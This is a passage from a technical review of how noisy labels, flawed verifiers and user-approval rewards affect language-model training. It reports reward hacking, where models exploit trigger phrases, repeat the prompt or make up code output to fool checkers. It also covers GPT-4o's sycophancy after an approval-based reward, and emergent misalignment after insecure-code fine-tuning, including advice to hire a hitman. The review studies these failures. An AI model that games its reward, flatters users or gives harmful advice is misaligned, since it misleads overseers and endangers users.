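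*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead blames leaked test questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of more than half of the MATH-500 problems from their opening words, while Llama3.1-8B could do this for only 3.8%. On a benchmark that the models could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies network layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

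These explanations are compatible, because clipping could strengthen recall as easily as it strengthens code-writing. The weak results on the 2025 competition suggest that memory plays a part. Shao and colleagues warn in their revision that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models may not reflect any improvement in ability.

### One in six "wrong" answers was right

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that many of the supposedly wrong labels were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases the checker rejected a correct answer because it was written in a different form. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, then used a symbolic checker and a second model to compare these with the "wrong" labels. They removed 16.4% of the examples,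 which left 12,769. A manual check of 100 decisions made by the final version of the second model found no mistakes.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set, in which every label really was wrong, and compared it with the same model trained on correct labels:

| Test | Loss from wrong labels (points) |
|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 9.0 |
| AIME | 10.0 |
| AMC | 8.5 |

In a separate comparison of noise rates, Zhu and Kang found no safe level. The average loss grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% of labels wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

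In the original experiment, training on wrong labels had produced a MATH-500 score only 5 points lower than training on correct ones. The hidden correct labels probably explain some of the difference between the two teams' results, but the teams' training settings may also have differed. The coin-toss result is unaffected because that experiment used no labels.

Training on wrong labels still improved the model's first attempts, but rewarding any boxed answer worked as well or better, by up to 5.6 points. The model had therefore probably learned little more than the required format from the wrong labels. When given several attempts at each problem, the model trained on wrong labels solved up to 6.1 percentage points fewer problems than the untrained model.

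The wrong labels were easy to match because they were the model's own mistakes. Its average training reward was 149% higher with wrong labels than with correct ones, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going very well. The model also reasoned less, averaging 932 tokens per answer on AIME problems, compared with 1,343 after training on correct labels.

Zhu and Kang also tried random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as labels. This left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy, although rewards decided by coin toss had helped it in the earlier study. Unlike a random reward, a random label stays fixed, so the correct answer is almost never rewarded, while a wrong answer occasionally matches by accident. When only one answer in a group is rewarded, training pushes the model very strongly toward it, which may be why these rare matches did so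 much damage.

Changing the algorithm did not solve the problem. Zhu and Kang tested five alternatives to standard GRPO with half of the labels wrong. None improved on it by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points behind training on correct labels. One of the five was the forward correction from the previous section, which they gave the true noise rate. A wrong answer key rewards one particular mistake, which violates that method's assumption about errors.

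### Errors made by human annotators

Wrong labels made by a model might be unusually harmful, so Zhu and Kang also ran tests on BIRD, a dataset with natural errors. It pairs questions about databases with queries that should retrieve the answers. A model's query earns a reward if it returns the same result as the annotator's query. Zhu and Kang examined 600 random training examples and found errors in 372 (62%). One author corrected each faulty example and another checked the correction.

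They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on both versions of the data and tested them on a separate set of 498 questions, in which another group had corrected 161 errors. Every model scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples. The forward correction again gave no consistent benefit, and models trained with it on the faulty data scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on the corrected data.

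This is stronger evidence about the errors developers actually face than the mathematics experiments are, and it doesn't depend on a single model family. But the models went through a tiny training set ten times, so each faulty query could affect them repeatedly. The harm might be smaller with a large dataset that a model sees once. Still, making 372 corrections is little work for a gain of this size.

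### When does a wrong answer key matter?

In supervised learning, every wrong label changes the model, but in RLVR a wrong label has an effect only if the model sometimes gives that answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label *active* if the model can produce it and *inactive* if it cannot.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, makes one common mistake 30% of the time and makes other mistakes 10% of the time. If the answer key contains something the model never writes, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. If the key contains the common mistake, that mistake has an advantage of about 1.53 in a large group, and every other answer, including the correct one, has −0.65. Youden's J is then negative for this question, even if the verifier's average J over all questions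 is well above zero. A random flip might be reversed the next time the question comes up, but this wrong key rewards the same mistake each time.

The distinction is a matter of degree in practice, because a language model gives almost any answer some tiny probability. To create clear cases, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. For inactive noise, they replaced correct labels with text that the model was very unlikely to write. For active noise, they used wrong answers that the model had just given. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests and on three tests of science and general knowledge:

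| Labels wrong | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other tests, inactive | Other tests, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.8 | 24.8 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

At 90% inactive noise, the 80 remaining correct labels were enough to raise the mathematics average by more than 11 points, whereas 90% active noise left the model worse than before training. Between 30% and 70%, the two kinds of noise differed by less than two points in mathematics. It is unclear why active noise did so much more harm at 10%, where both datasets still had 720 correct labels, though chance differences between runs may be part of the reason.

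Correct labels can compensate for wrong ones because all questions share the same parameters. Practice on a correctly labelled problem in algebra also helps with a mislabelled one. Yang and colleagues proved that, early in training, correct answers gain on the wrong labels as long as the share of wrong labels is below

τG_c / (τG_c + G_n)

Here G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labelled and mislabelled questions, and τ measures how much practice on correctly labelled questions helps with mislabelled ones. The proof assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong answer in the key. If τ is 0.5 and the advantages are equally large, the limit is one third. If the wrong labels are inactive, G_n is zero and the limit is 100%.

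Yang and colleagues used this early progress to repair labels. Their method replaces a label with the model's most common answer if that answer has usually been the most common so far and is becoming more so. When half of the labels were wrong, the method raised the mathematics average from 36.1 to 44.9 for inactive noise and from 35.5 to 41.9 for active noise. At 90% active noise, the average reached only 25.1, about where the model had started. Keeping only the examples with the lowest loss, a common remedy for image classifiers, reduced the average to 18.1 under 50% active noise. In GRPO, a low loss often means that all the answers in a group received the same reward, so it is a poor guide to whether the label is right.

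### Why some models tolerate 70% wrong labels

Some models can still learn when most of the labels repeat their own mistakes. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced correct labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer, so training rewarded errors the model already tended to make. Qwen models still benefited from training in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models in the same subjects, and a Qwen model on puzzles about graphs and grids, did clearly worse once half of the labels were wrong.

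The Qwen models needed very few correct labels. With only eight training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 before its training reward levelled off. A run with 2,048 problems had gained no more by the same step. A dataset of 2,048 problems with 70% wrong labels still contains about 614 correct ones, far more than eight. Rahman and colleagues also used only problems that the model solved in some but not all of its 16 attempts, so it could learn something from nearly every correct label.

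Llama models seemed to memorise answers instead. When trained on eight problems, Llama-3.2-3B came close to its maximum training reward in 55 steps, compared with 302 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but Llama's test scores rose much less. Its training reward was almost the same however many labels were wrong, which suggests it learned wrong answers as easily as right ones. Its reasoning often did not support its final answer, even when that answer was correct.

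To test whether pretraining explained the difference, Rahman and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning for 43,500 problems. This version improved even when 70% of the labels were wrong. A version fine-tuned on the reasoning without the extra pretraining did not improve meaningfully at that noise level. Tolerance of wrong labels therefore depends largely on what the model has already learned.

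These results are compatible with Zhu and Kang's. Rahman and colleagues mainly asked whether a model still improves, while Zhu and Kang asked how much better it would have been with correct labels. A model can improve a great deal on noisy data and still finish several points behind one trained on correct labels. At low noise rates, the two sets of results nearly agree. Rahman and colleagues found performance close to the clean runs in most settings with up to 30% wrong labels, and Zhu and Kang measured an average loss of only 1.5 points at 10%.

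### Delay, plateau and collapse

A wrong answer key repeats its error on one question. A flaw in the verifier itself can repeat across all questions, and Egashira and colleagues studied this case by adding errors to a perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They distinguish three bad outcomes:

- **Delay:** the model learns more slowly but ends up about as accurate as with a perfect verifier.
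- **Plateau:** accuracy rises, then settles at a lower level.
- **Collapse:** accuracy falls during training, sometimes almost to zero.

The table gives accuracy after training for two small models:

| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
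| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2%. Random errors and format errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo had not caught up by the end when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. A model can avoid a format error by switching to another format. Accepting near misses made scores plateau, because almost every answer soon earned a reward and the rewards no longer favored more precise answers.

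The two keywords had very different effects because they came with different behaviour. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start and then reasoned more or less as usual. With "python", they wrote code they could not run and made up its output. In both cases nearly all answers eventually earned a reward, so the advantages vanished and learning stopped. By then the "python" models had lost the ability to do the sums.

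Qwen3 may have learned less than even its plateau at 64.3% suggests. Without any training, it scored 53.3% at a lower sampling temperature, where it chose its most probable answers more often. Much of the rise from 20.6% may therefore come from more consistent answers rather than better arithmetic.

### Why the initial error rate does not predict the outcome

To find out which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo with 51 different three-word phrases, each of which earned a reward whenever it appeared. For each phrase they measured how often the untrained model used it and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. The second measure, which they call the *conditional advantage*, is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to those answers. Four examples show how the two measures combine:

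| Phrase that earned a reward | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that tend to accompany correct answers spread as the model improves, and accuracy plateaus. Phrases that accompany wrong answers cause a collapse if they are common at the start. The prompt contained the words "reason step by step", and the model learned to earn its reward by repeating the prompt. A phrase that accompanies wrong answers can disappear if it is rare at the start, probably because correct answers become common first, and the phrase gives little advantage once most answers earn a reward.

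The error rate before training would not have predicted these differences. The verifiers that rewarded "add the first" and "let me verify" began with similarly few false positives, but only the former limited the model's accuracy. Egashira and colleagues also changed the verifier that accepted near misses to accept them on only one side of the right answer. This removed about half of the errors but led to worse results, probably because it taught the model to guess too high or too low.

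A very high error rate can also do little lasting damage. One verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both eventually learned the task.

The harm also depends on the model's starting habits and on how reliably the trigger works. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never used the word "python", so the trigger that ruined the other models had no effect on it. When "python" earned an undeserved reward only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally.

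Like any other average, Youden's J can mislead a developer who measures it only once. A verifier that accepts a rare keyword may start with a J close to 1. As the keyword becomes more common in the model's answers, the false-positive rate approaches 100% and J approaches zero. Judging models have similar weaknesses. In several studies covered by Gupta and Joshi's survey, models in training learned to win approval with stock phrases or empty answers.

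### Incomplete software tests can be nearly harmless

Incomplete tests also repeat their errors, since a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how this affects training, using 250 Python exercises from MBPP. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B five times with the original tests, about three per exercise, and five times with an extended set of about 105 per exercise, keeping everything else the same.

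The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the fuller tests did. But models trained with the fuller tests solved only 0.20 percentage points more of 292 new exercises, and the true difference was probably no larger than 0.75 points. The difference also stayed below Zhang's preset limit of 1.5 points in experiments with two other model families.

These tests did less harm than a wrong answer key because they still accepted most correct programs. When a correct program and a wrong one both pass, they receive the same reward, so GRPO favours neither. Training makes wrong programs more likely relative to correct ones only when the group contains no correct program to receive the same reward. In the main experiment, about 12% of the groups with a passing program had no passing program that would also have passed the fuller tests.

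The models also had no general trick to learn, because a wrong program that passes the weak tests for one exercise is usually useless for another. About 15% of the rewarded programs failed the fuller tests, both early and late in training, and Zhang's audit confirmed that about half of these were wrong. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, so training does not seem to have taught new ones.

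The result is reassuring only for short training runs on small models. Training with either set of tests improved accuracy on new MBPP exercises by less than three points, so errors had little learning to damage. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a quarter of that improvement. A more capable model might also find a weakness that many exercises share, such as a way to interfere with the testing software.

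### How the findings fit together

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the type of error determines what kind of harm it does, while the error rate determines how large the harm is within each type. The experiments above suggest two questions to ask about any error:

| Error | Can correct answers still earn a reward? | Does one trick work on many questions? | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
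| Random flips | Yes, more often than wrong ones | No | Slower learning |
| Rejection of one format | Yes, in another format | No | Delay |
| Incomplete tests | Usually | Not in the cases tested | Inflated reward, little change in accuracy |
| Wrong key the model cannot match | No | No | Wasted questions |
| Wrong key that repeats the model's mistake | No | No | Loss that grows with the share of wrong keys |
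| Keyword or phrase that fools the verifier | Yes | Yes | Plateau or collapse |

The difference between random and repeated errors explains most of the apparent conflict between these studies. Lv et al. and Plesner et al. flipped rewards at random and found that RLVR tolerates a great deal of noise. Zhu and Kang used answer keys that repeated the model's own mistakes and found that noise is destructive. The same questions apply to rewards without an answer key, such as users' approval, which a model may be able to win with flattery on almost any topic.

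Gupta and Joshi classify Zhu and Kang's wrong labels as errors that a model cannot exploit. But the model seems to have exploited them, since it earned far more reward from the wrong labels than from correct ones. It did so one question at a time, which may be why accuracy fell by several points rather than collapsing.

The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Egashira and colleagues designed their triggers by hand, and nobody knows how often real verifiers contain flaws as easy to exploit.

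The type of error also affects which remedy is likely to work. Wrong answer keys need correcting, as in the database experiment. For incomplete tests, Zhang found that 16 sample programs per exercise, written before training, predicted fairly well which exercises would reward programs that fail the fuller tests, so developers can improve the tests for those exercises first.

Egashira and colleagues studied verifiers that a model can fool, and tried replacing them with a perfect verifier on some training steps. Doing this on one step in ten mostly turned a plateau into a delay in learning, but preventing a collapse required the perfect verifier on half the steps. In most cases the model kept using the trigger that fooled the faulty verifier and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then rewarded every answer equally, so the model learned only from the steps with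 the perfect verifier.

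## What does noisy feedback do to a model's behaviour?

Random mistakes in feedback mostly weaken training, but a model can still improve when more than 40% of the comparisons it learns from are wrong. Consistent mistakes change how the model behaves. For example, a chatbot can learn to flatter users if they slightly prefer agreeable answers. A few thousand examples of harmful advice on one subject can also lead a model to give harmful answers on other subjects.

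### What one comparison does

Reward models learn from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap between two answers' scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer one to the other. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the same rule to train the language model directly, without a separate reward model. The score of an answer is

β × log(its probability now / its probability before preference training)

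where β is a constant that the developer chooses. The loss for each comparison is the same as for a reward model.

Each training step pushes the model toward the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the reported preference. If the model is 90% confident that the better answer is preferred, a correct label pushes with a strength of 0.1 in the right direction, and a flipped label pushes with a strength of 0.9 in the wrong direction. If 20% of labels are flipped, the average push is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.1, so further training weakens the correct preference until the model's confidence falls to 80%, where the pushes balance.

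Flips also shrink strong preferences more than slight ones. If careful raters would choose an answer 90% of the time, a flip rate of 0.2 lowers that to 74%, and the learned gap between the two answers' scores falls by more than half, from 2.2 to 1.05. If they would choose it 60% of the time, the gap falls by about 40%.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applies the standard correction for random flips, which subtracts a share of the loss for the opposite label. In DPO, this adds η/(1 − 2η) to the force of every comparison. With η = 0.2 it adds 1/3, so in the example above a correct label pushes with 0.43 and a flipped one with 1.23. The average push is then 0.1 in the right direction, exactly what clean labels would give. Each flipped label does more harm, but the correct labels gain the same force and there are more of them.

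An earlier remedy, conservative DPO, smooths the labels by mixing in a share η of the loss for the opposite label. On average, this has the same effect as flipping a share η of the labels at random a second time. In the example, the model's confidence would settle at 68% instead of 80%.

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, 40% of them flipped. A sentiment classifier then scored the reviews. Plain DPO averaged 0.88 and conservative DPO, which smooths the labels, averaged 0.83. The robust loss averaged 0.99, the same as training on clean labels. When they trained a reward model first, smoothing did help, raising the score from 0.78 with no correction to 0.87, and the robust loss raised it to 0.94.

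Their theory leads to the same squared law as for other noisy labels, so at a flip rate of 0.4 the robust loss should need about 25 times as many comparisons as clean training. In this experiment it matched clean training without extra data, probably because writing a positive review is easy. For real chatbot preferences, the flip rate was unknown, so they assumed 0.1. There, the robust loss improved Llama-2-7B's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for plain DPO.

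### How much noise can preference training absorb?

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) made the most systematic early measurements in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained T5-Large, a model with 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and to answer as an assistant. They took the true preferences from a much larger reward model and corrupted them at rates from 5% to 50%. They then used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model's outputs beat those of the model they started with.

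Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of noise reduced the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase reduced it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, with a win rate above 50%, but did harm when the preferences were completely random.

The squared law for effective sample size predicts a curve of this shape. Flipping 30% of the labels cuts the effective amount of data about sixfold, and going from 30% to 45% cuts it another sixteenfold.

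Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of noise: a constant flip rate, flips that were more common when two answers were close in quality, and random errors in the scores. All three did similar harm. But none of them favoured a particular kind of answer, so the result may not hold for noise that does. Stronger regularisation didn't help, and more dropout made the results worse. Discarding low-confidence comparisons helped with some kinds of noise.

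Later work found substantial losses at lower noise rates. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) used DPO to train language models on partly flipped labels and compared them with a model trained on the original labels. Their win rate against that model was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped, where 50% would mean no loss.

Their own method weights each comparison separately. A comparison keeps its full weight if the model's prediction matches its label or differs only slightly. If the prediction strongly contradicts the label, the method reduces its weight or reverses it. The resulting model did no worse with 30% of labels flipped than with 10%, and it beat plain DPO trained on the original labels, some of which may also have been wrong.

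Any such method is limited in how well it can find individual flips. Suppose a developer knows the true gap d between two scores and considers a flip as likely as not. The best possible guess about whether a single label has flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3. With one label per pair, a developer can therefore detect flips on obvious pairs but not on close ones.

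### Noise that depends on the content

Experiments with artificial flips usually treat the original labels as clean, but those labels often contain many errors. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of 8,000 supposedly clean labels in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. If every disagreement were a labelling mistake, adding 20% random flips would raise the true error rate to about 34%. This is an upper estimate because the reward model also makes mistakes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that noise in public datasets ranges from about 4% to nearly 50%, and argues that the rate is usually higher for complex or ambiguous prompts.

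To allow for this, *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. If the estimate is 50%, the pair has no influence on training. If it is higher and the model is uncertain, training reverses the label.

Methods that overrule labels assume there is a right answer to recover. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that disagreement can reflect ambiguity or different values, and cites evidence that majority votes under-represent some social groups. If a fifth of raters consistently want blunter answers than the rest, a method that reverses labels that contradict a model's predictions could treat those raters' choices as labelling errors and remove their preference from the data. In other cases there may be no preference to recover. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends checking that raters have stable preferences before deciding how to combine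 or personalise them.

Conflicting preferences can also teach a model something that no rater intended. When Liu and colleagues, who built the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, mixed pairs that reflected opposite preferences, their reward models tended to learn superficial cues such as text formatting. This was probably because the conflicting judgements about content cancelled out, while a weak preference for certain formatting was shared across all the pairs. Stating the intended preference for each pair helped them avoid the problem.

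### Learning from two weak answers

A comparison can be useful even when both answers are worse than the model could write itself. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback after removing all answers by stronger models. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers lowered its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same answers, each paired with a worse one, raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5.

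A simpler experiment shows how this works. Geng and colleagues trained a smaller Llama model on answers with different numbers of bold section headings, then counted the headings it wrote:

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three headings in both answers | 6.1 |

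Fine-tuning trained the model to imitate answers with three headings, so it wrote fewer headings than before. DPO taught it that more headings were better, and it wrote far more of them than any answer in the data contained.

The same principle worked for general quality. The developers of Tülu 3, an openly documented chatbot, had collected answers from large models and had GPT-4o rate them, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues used no ratings. They treated answers from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters as preferred and answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model as rejected. Training on these pairs raised the average score from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in only 80.5% of pairs, but using GPT-4o's choices instead gave no improvement (62.9).

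Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in space, and it is more accurate the closer it points to the true direction. Training the student to prefer one teacher's labels to another's moves it along the difference between the two teachers' directions. Errors that the teachers share cancel in the subtraction. The student improves if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap

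where α_c, α_r and α₀ are the cosines between the true direction and the chosen teacher, the rejected teacher and the student. The overlap measures how closely the teachers' remaining errors line up with the student's. With cosines of 0.5 and 0.3 for the teachers and 0.8 for the student, the student improves as long as the overlap is below 0.09, even though it starts out better than both teachers. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so the overlap is usually small. It may be larger if all three models have learned the same misconceptions. Training for too long also lets the teachers' errors build up.

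Training the student to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model lowered its score, perhaps because even the rejected answers were much better than the student's own. Training it to prefer answers from a model much weaker than itself gave smaller gains than the difference in quality would suggest.

Preference training learns from the differences between answers, so it can cancel errors that both answers share. But it can also greatly exaggerate a small difference that recurs for the wrong reason. In the heading experiment, training on pairs of answers that differed by one heading led to answers with 81 headings. Raters' slight preference for flattery could have a similar effect.

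### User approval as a reward

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with a weighted combination of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

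User approval was an auxiliary objective with a consistent error. A thumbs-down often identifies a real failure, but users also tend to favour agreeable answers. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, random rating errors would average out, but the preference for agreement would remain.

A small change in the weight of a noisy reward, such as approval, can reverse what a model learns. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point less than an honest one on the main reward and 3 points more on approval. If approval has a weight of 0.2, the honest answer scores 0.4 points higher overall, but if the weight is 0.5, the flattering answer scores 0.5 points higher.

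OpenAI's tests missed the problem for related reasons. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, but such trials rely partly on thumbs ratings, so they shared the bias of the new reward. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers and released the update.

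OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed only the approval reward, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat problems with personality and honesty as reasons to block a release. It still described user ratings as a useful signal.

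### Broad misbehaviour from narrow bad data

Wrong examples in supervised fine-tuning can affect behaviour far outside their own subject. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. When they asked it eight questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including one suggesting that a user hire a hitman to kill her husband. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, while a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time.

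This effect is called emergent misalignment. The eight questions make it look more common than it is, because the researchers picked them to show interesting behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They also found it when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers, although a reward carries much less information than a written example.

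"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" traces the misalignment to a pattern of internal activity it calls the "toxic persona", which is also active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The paper's explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that training on bad examples makes a malicious character more active because this raises the probability of all those examples at once. The model then picks up the character's other habits too.

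*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes this account. It found no general direction of misalignment that carried over between models. How badly a model answered a question depended largely on how close the question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. Closer questions tended to get worse answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour.

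The effect also varies greatly between models. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their training runs. But Wang and colleagues cite experiments with other kinds of data in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in different ways.

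Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early prevents misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment in seven training runs. In five of them, they could have stopped when the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment. Betley and colleagues, who studied a different model, found that its coding skill kept improving after misalignment began to rise, and doubted that early stopping would be enough.

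### How much bad data does it take?

Three studies diluted bad examples with good ones and then tested GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues mixed right and wrong answers to the same kind of request, and so did *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025). *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations.

| Study | Bad data | Test questions | Misbehaviour |
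|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Subtly wrong health advice | Ordinary | Appears at 25% bad data |
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | Ordinary | Mild at 75% bad data |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong finance, health or legal answers | Ordinary | Noticeable only above 75% bad data |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code | Ordinary | Under 0.4% of answers, even at 90% bad data |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code | Answer requested as a Python string | 22% of answers at 20% bad data |

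Ouyang and colleagues' result deserves little weight, because their own graphs contradict their conclusion that safety drops dramatically at 10% bad data. The other results suggest there is no single threshold. Wang and colleagues also saw the toxic persona become more active at only 5% bad data, when the model still passed every behavioural test.

The last two rows describe the same kind of model, which behaved well in ordinary conversation and badly when a question resembled its coding data. Some misbehaviour remained on such questions when only 5% of the training examples were insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues obtained a similar result by training GPT-4o on a set of recipes. The 20% that were fish recipes all contained poison, and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored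 on a fishing trip.

The overall share of bad examples can therefore be misleading. Only 20% of the recipes were poisonous, but 100% of the fish recipes were, and adding safe recipes for other dishes does not change what the model learns about fish. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, however, good and bad answers shared a subject, so the good ones competed directly with the bad.

This is also a reason to be careful about apparent cures. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment with about 35 training steps on good examples, but they tested with ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation and could still bring out the bad behaviour with prompts that resembled code. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), mixing unrelated conversations into harmful financial, medical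 or sports advice also failed to remove misalignment, and the subject of the advice affected misalignment far more than the mixing did.

### Consistent harm and random mistakes

The same share of random mistakes would probably not have these effects. Suppose a quarter of the medical answers in a dataset are wrong. If the errors are unrelated, such as doses that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, they push the model in different directions. But if every wrong answer plays down a danger, a single change in the model's behaviour makes all of them more probable. That change may be a general willingness to harm the user, which would also affect its answers on many other subjects.

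The best evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment by Betley and colleagues that changed the apparent purpose of the errors. They trained models on the same insecure code, but in these examples the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. These models did not become broadly misaligned in ordinary tests, and Betley and colleagues conclude that the examples' apparent intent matters, not just their content. Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on such data did misbehave when a prompt mentioned an educational purpose, so the changed context limited the effect but did not remove it.

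Natural mistakes provide weaker evidence. When Wang and colleagues trained models on incorrect answers written by people, the models became broadly misaligned only if they had also become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. However, these answers differed from the artificial ones in ways other than how consistent their errors were.

Burns and colleagues compared random and systematic errors at the same rate in their weak-to-strong experiments, but they measured accuracy, not harmful behaviour. A direct test would fine-tune two copies of one model on the same questions, with the same share of wrong answers and equally serious errors. The errors would be unrelated to each other in one copy's data and would all put the user at risk in the other's. The experiments described here do not make that comparison, so the claim that random mistakes are safer in this respect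 is still an inference.

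## When is an expensive noisy signal worth buying?

An expensive noisy signal is worth buying when the cheap proxy is biased and the budget covers enough samples to average out the noise. The number of samples needed grows with the square of the noise and falls with the square of the proxy's bias, so beating a slightly biased proxy takes a very large number of samples. It is often cheaper to buy fewer samples and use them to correct the proxy.

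### The break-even point

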